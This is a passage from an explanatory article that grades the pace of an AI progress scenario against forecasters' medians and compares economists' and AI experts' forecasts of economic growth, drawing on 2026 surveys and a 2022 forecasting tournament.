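A pace of 65% of the scenario's is close to what Kokotajlo's median implied. If the scenario's clock started in April 2025 and the pace stays at 65%, a milestone that the scenario puts in the middle of 2027 would arrive in about September 2028. Kokotajlo's median at publication was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031, so progress in 2025 was slower than in the scenario but much faster than Lifland's median required. The calculation is crude because progress in the scenario speeds up as AI begins to do AI research, and a small delay before that point could become a long one.

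A pace grade provides evidence years before the main event, but it averages very different measures, and an error in the starting point can distort it. In replies to readers, the AI Futures Project gives the example of uplift, which is how much AI speeds up the people who develop it. The authors set their starting figure for early 2025 too high because METR had not yet published a study that found AI was slowing some programmers down. By late 2025, uplift had risen to roughly the starting level they had assumed. It therefore scored badly despite having risen a good deal, and one of the authors thinks the grade is arguably too harsh.

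One reader had a chatbot redo the estimate in March, and it got 70%, give or take ten points. It gave more weight to company revenues and to AI's growing skill at using computers, and less to benchmarks with known faults. Nobody can say whether 70% or 65% is the right estimate, because the authors didn't fix the weights in advance.

The grade is also compatible with Cotra's finding that AI is ahead of schedule. The scenario described faster progress than she expected, so actual progress can fall between the two forecasts. The grades also cover different periods, because the project's grading period ended with 2025 and Cotra's began two weeks later.

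### Economists and AI experts on the same questions

Economists and people who work on AI often seem to describe different futures, and two articles from 2026 appear to disagree about whether making numerical forecasts narrows the gap. Faster, Please!'s *AI's phony war?* claims that when both sides have to forecast, "the divide mostly vanishes—except where it matters most". Asterisk reports that the gap persists even when people have an incentive to close it. The two accounts fit different studies, which had different respondents and questions.

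The first description matches the survey in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked 69 economists and 52 AI experts from companies and policy organizations to forecast the US economy. Participants gave forecasts first based on their overall view of the future, then under three scenarios for AI in 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. The table gives the median forecasts of yearly GDP growth.

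| Period and assumption | Economists | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| 2025–2029, overall view | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 2025–2029, if AI progress is rapid | 3.3% | 3.7% |
| 2045–2049, overall view | 2.5% | 3.0% |
| 2045–2049, if AI progress is rapid | 3.5% | 5.3% |

The groups also agree about near-term AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), a summary of the survey, reports that economists gave a 61% chance to at least moderate progress by 2030 and AI experts gave 62%. Their growth forecasts differ most in the rapid scenario, to which economists gave only a 14% chance. If both groups gave it that chance, the 1.8-percentage-point difference in the last row would add only a quarter of a point to the gap between their average forecasts. So a serious disagreement about what powerful AI would do can be barely visible in an overall forecast.

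Asterisk cites a 2022 tournament in which the Forecasting Research Institute asked 89 superforecasters and 80 AI experts for the chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100. The superforecasters' median started at 5% and the AI experts' at 25%. The organizers rewarded participants for explaining their reasoning and for predicting what the other group would say. After the discussion, the superforecasters' median had dropped to 2.5% and the AI experts' hadn't changed. In a follow-up study, 22 people with opposing views each spent 20 to 80 hours on the other side's arguments, and their forecasts didn't converge either.

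These results are compatible. Karger and colleagues asked for a typical growth rate over five years, while the tournament's participants estimated the chance of one extraordinary year at any time this century. Two people can agree that growth will most likely be around 2.5% and still disagree tenfold about the chance of an explosion. Even a year of 15% growth would bring a five-year average to only 5% if growth in the other four years was 2.5%. The tournament also compared AI experts with superforecasters, not with economists, so it is weaker evidence about economists than Asterisk's headline suggests.

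Karger and colleagues paid experts by the hour and gave prizes for the best explanations, so nobody earned more by being accurate or by agreeing. They invited 4,866 experts, of whom 147 finished the survey. The researchers acknowledge that people with the most extreme expectations of AI may be missing. They also suspect that the charts of past growth on the survey page may have drawn forecasts towards historical rates.

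The institute also surveys another panel of AI and economics experts every month, which offers a partial check on these results. In February 2026, the panel's members gave the rapid scenario a higher probability than the people in this survey had, but their economic forecasts were nearly the same. This is consistent with people's views about the economy depending only loosely on their views about AI.

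Karger and colleagues divided the variation in economists' growth forecasts for 2030 into four parts. Each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a given AI scenario accounts for 79% of it, and uncertainty about which scenario will happen accounts for 5%. Disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario accounts for 16%, and disagreement about the chances of the scenarios accounts for 0.3%. So about 98% of the disagreement between economists is about how a given level of AI would affect growth, not how likely that level is.

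The economist Tom Cunningham reached the opposite conclusion in 2025, that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics". Both conclusions could be right, because he compared published forecasts from AI insiders with those from economists, while the 98% figure describes disagreement among economists. The rapid scenario also has no upper limit, so one person may imagine AI that barely qualifies and another something far more powerful. That difference would appear in the survey as a disagreement about economics. Karger and colleagues accept that this could weaken their conclusion, though they think the effect is small, based on the written explanations.

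The Forecasting Research Institute hopes that the survey will eventually show whose predictions to trust. The growth forecasts for 2030 will do little to show which of the two groups is more reliable, because their medians are the same. In the scenario where AI progress is rapid, the medians differ by 0.4 points, but the typical economist's own range runs from 1.2% to 5.5%. The forecasts for the late 2040s differ more. The tournament's question separates its two groups the most, since a year of 15% growth would favour the AI experts by 10 to 1. If no such year comes, the result will favour the superforecasters by only 1.3 to 1, and nobody can record it until after 2100.
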